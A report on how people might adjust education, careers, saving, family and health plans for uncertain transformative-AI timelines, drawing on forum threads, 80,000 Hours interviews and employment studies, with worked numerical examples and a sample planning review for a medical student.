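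When these sources disagree, a person can first check whether the disagreement affects the decision. Suppose the student's neighbours imply a 5% chance of transformative AI within ten years, an expert panel 20%, and a group with short timelines 70%. All three are below her 75% threshold for leaving her degree, so she can stay without deciding whom to believe. For a decision with a threshold of 25%, only the 70% estimate favours the change, so she has to weigh the sources. A simple average gives 32%, which narrowly favours the change. If she gives the panel twice the weight of each of the others, the average falls to 29%.

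Alexander similarly defers mostly to the AI Futures Project on timelines, though he prefers the dates given by its more cautious member. He also keeps some probability for dates after 2045, partly because intelligent people such as Narayanan and Kapoor find them plausible. On whether AI will be safe, he sees most specialists on one side and most other AI experts, along with common sense, on the other. He gives the two sides about equal weight, so he is left with his own opinion, which he describes as ignorant.

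### Giving up too much

People who believe in short timelines can also change their plans too much. Mowshowitz thinks those who worry about AI rarely react in proportion to their beliefs, and that ignoring the issue, as many do, is far from the worst mistake. To show that the problem is old, he tells a story about employees of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that worked on nuclear strategy, who supposedly didn't save for retirement because they expected a nuclear war. A reader of the forum copy looked for a source and couldn't find one, so the story may not be true.

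Borrowing heavily is a clear example of overreaction. Someone who takes out a loan due in 2033, expecting that money won't matter by then, still has to be able to repay it if she is wrong. She gains little by borrowing if she sets aside enough to repay the loan, and otherwise she may face ruin in a future that even most people with short timelines consider possible. Mowshowitz therefore advises against large debts, apart from a mortgage. He also advises people not to quit their jobs yet, since nobody can tell when AI will replace them.

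Pensions are a less clear case, partly because people overestimate how inaccessible the money is. In *Retirement Accounts and Short Timelines* (2024), Kaufman argues against keeping long-term savings in ordinary accounts just because the future looks strange. His example is the Roth 401(k), an American workplace pension that people pay into from taxed income. Savers can often withdraw their contributions early without a penalty by first moving them to another type of account, and the law protects much of the money if they go bankrupt. Kaufman later stopped contributing, which is consistent with the post because it was about where to keep savings, not how much to save.

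Contributing to a retirement account can be worthwhile even for someone who expects to withdraw the money early. Mowshowitz says that early withdrawal from an American retirement account costs 10% of the money, plus tax. Suppose an employer adds $500 to every $1,000 that a worker contributes. If she withdraws the whole $1,500 and pays the penalty, she has $1,350 before tax, which is more than the $1,000 she put in. Someone who gives up such an employer contribution because she expects transformative AI soon loses money in almost every scenario, including those in which she needs it soon.

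Deciding how much to save is harder. A contributor to the forum thread *How much money should we be saving for retirement* suggests scaling savings by the chance that transformative AI will not have arrived by retirement. A person who puts that chance at 40% would save 40% as much as usual. But if transformative AI had not arrived by then, she would have to live on 40% of the pension she had wanted, and the first $10,000 of a pension matters much more than the last.

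A simple model shows how much difference this makes. Suppose she would normally divide $1 million of lifetime income equally between her working life and her retirement, and that an extra dollar is worth half as much to her when she is twice as rich. If she has a 40% chance of needing the retirement money, she should set aside about $286,000, ignoring investment returns. That is 57% of the usual $500,000, rather than 40%. The contributor's calculations also suggested saving somewhat more than the simple rule implies. The model assumes that savings are worthless after transformative AI arrives. If they might grow quickly while wages fall, as the same contributor suggests, she should save even more.

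A sense of urgency can lead to bad decisions in smaller matters as well. Sarah warns that people who think they have very little time treat every opportunity as one of the last, and so spend money they later wish they had kept. They also stop noticing options that take years to bring benefits, which would be valuable if they had more time than they thought.

The Mowshowitz advice dates from 2023, and AI has advanced a great deal since. According to a later note on the forum copy, the advice needs an update but its core messages still seem true. One reader replied that a stall in AI progress, or rules that kept life much the same, now seemed less likely. That raises *p*, so some plans that were sensible in 2023 may now have passed the threshold for changing them. But it doesn't reduce *L* for someone with no savings and a secure job.

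Social pressure can also lead people to make drastic changes they can't undo. Critics sometimes ask why those who fear AI haven't emptied their pensions, and Mowshowitz considers the wish to satisfy such critics a very bad reason to do something irreversible. Someone who sees a 30% chance of near-term transformative AI can take it seriously by learning new skills or changing what she works on, while still paying into her pension every month.

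## What would adjusting a plan involve?

People who take transformative AI into account can pick a shorter course, save a little more or less, bring a trip forward, or spend some evenings learning a new skill. Most of these changes would do little harm if AI transformed nothing. Giving up a qualification, savings or good health would do more harm, because people would need them in a normal future.

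### Training and career

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found no widespread job losses in payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026. But in occupations where AI can do much of the work, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds was 19% lower than it would have been had it kept pace with employment of people the same age in occupations where AI can do less. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

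According to the economists' summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, young people's employment fell by about 11% from November 2022 in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the others. The 19% figure is the relative difference between the two (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), not the share of jobs young people lost in exposed occupations, and about half of it comes from growth in less exposed work. Employers mostly hired fewer young people and did not let many more go, so the change mainly affects people still looking for a first job.

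Economists disagree about how much of the fall in entry-level hiring AI caused. One rival explanation is remote work, which spread slightly earlier than generative AI and makes junior staff harder to train. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026) describes a study of four countries by Lambert and Schindler, in which remote work explained the fall better than AI did. The two causes are hard to separate, because generative AI can help with many of the jobs that people can do from home. Steele and Cruz also describe a study of nearly 22,000 firms, in which the firms that spent the most on AI expanded their workforce by 10% in two years, mainly in entry-level roles. They doubt that AI caused this growth, since these firms spent only about $33 a month per employee on it.

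Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find the gap after allowing for remote work and rising interest rates, and after excluding technology firms. The falls are also concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, which remote work doesn't obviously explain. But the gap shrinks when the economists account for education, and it is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys. They say they can't yet tell how much of it is due to AI. According to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, other researchers have found similar effects on young people's hiring in the United States and Britain beginning in 2022, which is early for a technology most employers first saw in November of that year.

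A student can choose a first job without settling this dispute. If AI is the cause, she should look for work that relies on tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice and mentoring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment had risen among experienced workers in such occupations and fallen among young workers in occupations that rely on textbook knowledge. If remote work is the cause, she should look for an employer who will train her in person. Working beside experienced colleagues makes sense under either explanation, and would still be a good start if AI changed little.

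To help people choose an occupation, Steele and Cruz compared occupations' pay with their exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work AI could do. They averaged five sets of exposure estimates for 863 occupations. One set was their own, based on what people asked the AI systems Claude and ChatGPT to do in 2025. In the table, "high" and "low" mean above and below the median occupation.

| | Low exposure | High exposure |
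|---|---|---|
| High pay | Much of healthcare, including nursing; some skilled trades | Finance, computing, engineering, law, management |
| Low pay | Medical assistants, nursing aides | Office and administrative work |

Healthcare had the best balance of high pay and low exposure, although doctors, who are among the best paid, had close to median exposure.

The estimates behind these averages differ widely. The most exposed occupation was telephone operator in one set, genetic counsellor in another and wastewater treatment operator in a third. Steele and Cruz's own estimates also depend on their assumptions that AI could do 80% of the tasks Claude's users asked about most and 5% of the tasks nobody asked about. Because the estimates describe current AI and modest extensions of it, a medical student can learn more from them about her first years of training than about the decades after 2038.

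The number of jobs in a highly exposed occupation can even rise for a while. American banks cut the number of clerks per branch from 21 to 13 after they installed cash machines, according to 80,000 Hours' *Which skills will be most valuable in the future?*. But this made branches so much cheaper to run that banks opened more of them, and the total number of clerks rose for two decades. It fell only after customers moved to online banking.

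AI might raise wages across the economy before it eliminates them. The 80,000 Hours guide describes a model by the research institute Epoch AI in which AI can do every task by the early 2030s. In the model, average wages rise tenfold until about 2037, then crash to zero. If people remain necessary for just 1% of tasks, wages keep rising instead. Nobody knows which outcome is closer to the truth, so the guide advises people to learn skills that will gain value over the next ten years and to be ready to change again.

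It recommends skills that are valuable today and meet at least two of four conditions: they are hard to automate, people need them to develop or direct AI, they produce something that people would buy much more of if it became cheaper, and they take other workers a long time to learn. Waiting tables at an expensive restaurant is hard to automate, but many people could learn to do it. An electrician who specialises in data centres has less competition. In Virginia, where companies are building many data centres, electricians earn 37% more than the national average.

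Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, advises most students against retraining as plumbers. In an interview the organisation recorded in May 2026, he argued that a student who could become a consultant would give up a lot of pay, and that plumbers' wages might take a long time to catch up. The time depends on how fast wages change. For example, if consultants earn $90,000 and plumbers $60,000, and consultants' wages fall by 1% a year while plumbers' wages rise by 1%, the two will meet after about 20 years. If they change by 3% a year, they will meet after about seven. His advice is therefore weaker for someone who expects transformative AI soon. Todd does think AI strengthens the case for a trade for anyone who was already undecided between a trade and university.

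Medicine scores well on pay and exposure to AI, but 80,000 Hours says that spending eight years in medical school is much riskier than before, because so much could change in that time. Training as a nurse takes fewer years, and nurses with AI advice might take over some work that now requires a doctor. If nothing transformative happens, though, a nurse will probably earn much less than a specialist for several decades, so nursing is an expensive hedge for someone who could do either job and would enjoy both.

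In the forum thread *How do AI timelines affect how you live your life?*, from about 2022, a recently qualified doctor in India described a less demanding adjustment. The doctor had ruled out specialist programmes longer than ten years, expected AI and robots to take over radiology and surgery early, and thought psychiatry was safer because patients want a human. Since then, the number of radiologists has risen and therapy has become a popular use of AI. Limiting the length of training was a sensible precaution, even though the guesses about specialities look weaker now.

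This and the thread's other accounts are unchecked anecdotes from people who chose to reply.

People who have already started training can make smaller changes. 80,000 Hours lists actuary among the occupations that nobody should start training for now without thinking seriously about AI. A trainee actuary can finish the exams while asking for work that involves dealing with clients, managing projects or checking what AI systems produce. 80,000 Hours expects such work to gain value as AI does more of the routine analysis. If AI progress stalls, the trainee will have lost little and may be a better actuary.

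### Saving

Whether a person should save more or less depends on what she expects AI to do to money and wages. Suppose she will earn 100 in the first half of her life and 60 in the second, and her savings earn no interest. Suppose also that she has logarithmic utility, so an extra dollar is worth half as much to her when she spends twice as much. If AI poses no risk, she does best by saving 20 in the first half and spending 80 in each half.

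If there is a 20% chance that money will stop mattering before the second half, because AI has either provided everything or killed everyone, the amount she should save falls to about 11. If there is instead a 20% chance that AI will destroy her later wages, it rises to about 32, because she would then have only her savings. With a 20% chance of each and a 60% chance of neither, she should save about 28, the value of *s* that maximises ln(100 − *s*) + 0.6 × ln(60 + *s*) + 0.2 × ln(*s*).

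| Chance that money stops mattering | Chance that later wages vanish | Best saving | Spending in each half if neither happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 20 | 80, then 80 |
| 20% | 0% | 11 | 89, then 71 |
| 0% | 20% | 32 | 68, then 92 |
| 20% | 20% | 28 | 72, then 88 |

Expecting AI to come is therefore not enough for her to decide whether to save more or less. The American workers who worried about AI and expected to save less might fit the second row, although many of them were probably short of money.

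In this example, saving too much does little harm if nothing transformative happens. Spending 68 and then 92 is about as good for her as spending 79 in both halves, a loss of about 1%. Saving too little is worse if her wages vanish, because if she had saved 11, she would have only 11 to live on. Government support would reduce that danger. If the state guaranteed her 20 in the event that her wages vanished, her best saving would fall from 32 to about 26.

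Todd (2024), in *How can an ordinary person prepare for AGI?*, recommends building up large savings in case wages collapse. He argues in the 80,000 Hours interview that AI will eventually make labour less important and capital more important, because whoever owns the most robots and chips will produce the most. In Maresca's model, saving more also gives a household a larger share of AI labour, unless every household increases its saving in the same proportion.

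Higher returns on capital would not by themselves change the third row of the table, where she saves more because she might lose her wages. If she lost her wages and her savings tripled, each dollar saved would buy three times as much. But she would also be three times as rich, and with logarithmic utility she would value each extra purchase a third as much. The two effects cancel out, so she would still save 32.

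The forum post *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* gives the opposite advice, to take the family trip to Italy now. Like Kaufman, its author expects savings to matter little if AI goes either very well or very badly. A commenter under the post criticises the idea that a modest shareholding could one day be worth a fortune in space. For that to happen, the commenter argues, power would have to be concentrated enough to shut billions of people out permanently, but not so concentrated that the largest owners could dispossess the small ones.

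If neither future arrives, the $7,500 spent on the trip could instead have been invested and grown to about $53,000 in 40 years, at a return of 5% a year after inflation. Most families who can afford the trip could bear that loss once, but not if they used the same argument to justify a trip every summer.

Mowshowitz recommends saving most, but not all, of what one would save without AI, and treating the money as available at any time. He also points out that tax relief on an American retirement account eventually outweighs the 10% penalty for early withdrawal, though this may take too long for someone with short timelines. If the retirement account earns 6% a year and an ordinary account earns 5% after tax, the relief takes about 11 years to make up for the penalty. A worker who receives no employer contribution and expects to need the money within ten years might therefore keep some of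 it in an ordinary account.

Todd also sees a case for long-term, fixed-rate debt, which becomes easier to repay if AI brings an economic boom. For most people that means a mortgage, the only large debt Mowshowitz accepts. But Mowshowitz warns that owning a house ties up money and makes it harder to move. And an owner who loses her job to AI before she benefits from the boom still has to make the payments.

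Another option is to buy shares in companies that would profit from AI. In the thread *How much money should we be saving for retirement*, a computer science undergraduate planned to do this as protection against losing work to AI. This can work as a hedge because the shares should do well if AI takes programmers' work. If AI disappoints, the shares may fall but the job is safer. The hedge would fail if competition kept AI companies' profits low, or if a recession hit technology shares and programmers' jobs together. Mowshowitz objects that investing in a company short of funds helps it develop AI faster. He makes an exception for most of the largest technology companies, because they already have plenty of cash.

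Some people with short timelines have saved less and spent more, while others have kept saving. One contributor to the 2022 thread had made great sacrifices to retire early, but now spent more. Another, still in their twenties, worried less about saving for retirement. A third spent a little more on fun, including a trip to Thailand, but still planned to build up savings and retire early because having savings reduced their anxiety. The Indian doctor saved for a future in which AI took many jobs but developed slowly, reasoning that money would probably make no difference if AGI arrived quickly.

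### Family and health

People who want children can lose the most by waiting for clearer news about AI. A woman who is 35 in late 2026 and waits until early 2033, the median Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system, will be in her early forties. If nothing transformative has happened by then, she may have lost the chance to have a child for a reason that turned out to be mistaken.

Mowshowitz advises people to have children, and would consider changing that advice only for a very small number with unusually important roles in dealing with AI. He wouldn't hide the danger from his own children, but he sees no use in stressing that they might not grow up. The Indian doctor, who thought they would more likely than not be dead by their forties, still intended to marry and have children. They thought even a short life could be worth living. A reader who disagrees may decide differently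 even with the same timeline.

People also reported changes they might have wanted to make anyway. One contributor to the thread had returned to a partner of about ten years after a break-up, and another had asked out people they liked. Mowshowitz similarly suggests moving the things one most wants to do somewhat earlier. Returning to a partner can be just as valuable if the future turns out to be normal, unlike abandoning a degree.

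Health is more like saving, because AI could make it either more or less valuable. One contributor decided that strict attention to long-term health was no longer worthwhile and stopped worrying about dying in a car accident or from Covid, but soon found that eating too much unhealthy food made them feel worse straight away. But AI might also bring treatments that greatly extend life, which would make it more important to survive until then. Mowshowitz recommends staying healthy as preparation for a changed world.

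Neglecting one's health is also harder to undo than spending too much. Someone who cuts her pension contributions for five years can raise them again, but she may never fully reverse the damage from five years of heavy smoking. Exercise and sleep make people feel better within weeks, so they are worthwhile on almost any timeline. Short timelines are a better reason to skip a precaution that is unpleasant now and helps only after several decades.

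Some people also consider moving abroad. The Indian doctor wanted citizenship of a rich country within seven years, fearing that AI would destroy the value of India's cheap labour and that India couldn't afford to support those who lost work. Todd likewise recommends citizenship of a country likely to control the wealth from AGI. Moving to a richer country often raises a doctor's pay, so the plan could succeed even without transformative AI. But it may take the doctor away from parents and friends for years, and governments could change who qualifies for support.

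### Work on making the transition go well

People can also try to make the arrival of transformative AI safer, which *When is it worth personally preparing for AI disasters* calls one of the best ways to prepare. Self-protection alone is a weak reason to do this, since one person usually changes the overall risk very little. People who care about everyone else who would benefit have a stronger reason.

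Todd says in the 80,000 Hours interview that people have moved into such work within months. He suggests first learning about the main problems and organisations, then asking people in the field what they would do to get a particular job. He then suggests applying for jobs and fellowships, and doing a small project to show employers. The organisations also need managers, accountants, lawyers and people who can write for the public. Todd gives the example of Jess Whittlestone, who studied philosophy, worked on evidence-based policy and later became head of AI policy at a British think tank.

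He admits that many of these jobs are very competitive. Someone who gets no offers can spend a year or two learning a useful skill elsewhere, or help from their present job. If nothing transformative happened, three months of reading and applications would be a small loss, but leaving a secure job without an offer could be a large one. Experience in management or policy would still be useful in other fields, while expertise in controlling superintelligent systems might not.

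Todd also discusses whether to act now or gain influence first. He thinks someone who has spent ten years working their way up in government might be able to help 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate. Suppose a graduate can either start now, which helps only if transformative AI comes soon, or spend ten years gaining influence, which helps only if it comes later. She thinks there is a 30% chance it will come soon, and expects to be ten times as effective after those ten years. Starting now is then better only if the same amount of help does more than about 23 times as much good when transformative AI comes soon as when it comes later (0.7 × 10 / 0.3). If she instead thinks the chance is 70%, the figure falls to about four.

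Help might do more good if transformative AI arrives early, because fewer people will have prepared for it, but it is hard to defend the claim that it would do 23 times as much good. This supports Todd's view that most young people should plan for somewhat later dates than those in the shortest timelines, while people who already have the relevant skills or influence should act sooner.

Donating is quicker than changing jobs. Todd reports that METR, which measures AI capabilities, had ideas for about 30 projects but enough staff for only one or two in the following quarter. He also suggests correcting misconceptions about AI and building political support for a pause in its development. People can do either in the evenings while keeping an ordinary career. But a donor can't get her money back if her AI timeline proves wrong, so she should set aside what she would need in a normal future.

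Mowshowitz warns that people who join AI companies hoping to help usually end up making AI more powerful, which he believes makes the danger worse. Someone considering such a job could ask what they would work on in their first year and who could move them to something else. 80,000 Hours, which exists partly to steer people into work it considers important, urged readers in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) to check whether their actions matched their timelines. It also said that not everyone trying to do the most good should work on AI.

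### A review to copy

The Algorithmic Bridge's *How to Draft a Low-Cost AGI-Proof Plan* recommends writing a plan down well before deciding whether to carry it out. A written plan also makes it harder to forget later what one used to believe. A short version has five steps:

1. Write down a probability that transformative AI will arrive before a particular year, and a separate probability that it would upset your own plan.
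2. List every commitment that lasts more than five years, such as a course, a loan or a mortgage.
3. For each commitment, choose a hedge if there is one you could afford to have wasted.
4. Name the events that would make you revise the plan, and what you would do in response.
5. Set the date of the next review.

The 20-year-old medical student from the beginning of this report has already taken the first step for the years before she qualifies in 2038. She estimates a 30% chance that transformative AI will arrive by then and, if it does, a 50% chance that it will upset her plan.

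She also needs to estimate the risk over the years in which she will earn back her costs. Suppose that takes until 2050. If the chance of arrival is the same every year, a 30% chance over twelve years implies a 51% chance over 24 (1 − 0.7²). Multiplying by the same 50% gives a risk of about 25% that AI disrupts her plan before it has paid for itself.

Her course and her student loan are the two commitments on her list. She could choose a medical school that awards a bachelor's degree after three years, so she could leave in 2029 with a qualification. She could also put off choosing a speciality until she finishes medical school, say in 2032. She could borrow less by living at home. In some countries, including England, graduates repay student loans only when their income is above a certain level, so losing wages would do her less harm there than if she had borrowed from a bank.

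These hedges would also help if she discovered in her third year that she dislikes hospitals, or became ill and needed a break. But the three-year degree would be a poor hedge if employers thought little of it, so she should find out what earlier students did with theirs.

Choosing trigger events is harder. One contributor to the 2022 thread advised people with uncertain timelines to watch for strong signs that transformative AI was five to ten years away, but had no good ones to suggest when someone asked. The student can look for signs closer to her own work. The table shows her main decisions and the event that would change each. The second column gives her estimate of the chance of transformative AI before 2038, assuming it hasn't arrived and nothing else has changed her mind.

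| Year | Chance before 2038 | Decision | Event that would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 30% | Enrol on the course with a three-year degree | The school drops that degree: apply elsewhere |
| 2029 | 23% | Continue to the full medical degree | Hospitals may act on AI diagnoses without a doctor's signature: compare other careers before continuing |
| 2032 | 16% | Train in her preferred speciality | Its training posts have fallen by a third in two years: choose another |

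The chance falls because fewer years remain before 2038. If she still writes 30% in 2029, she has become more confident that AI will arrive soon, and should be able to say what persuaded her.

Three years is too long to wait between checks. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Todd gives the example of an AI system that can do 0.5% of a job. If that share grows eightfold each year, it will be 4% after one year, 32% after two and nearly all of the job after three. Progress in hospitals may be much slower, but checking her trigger events every January and July would take only an hour or so. She can leave the plan alone between those dates unless one of the events happens.

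She should also write down what would make her *less* worried, such as hospitals still being short of specialists in 2032 after several years of using AI. Otherwise her reviews could only give her reasons to leave.
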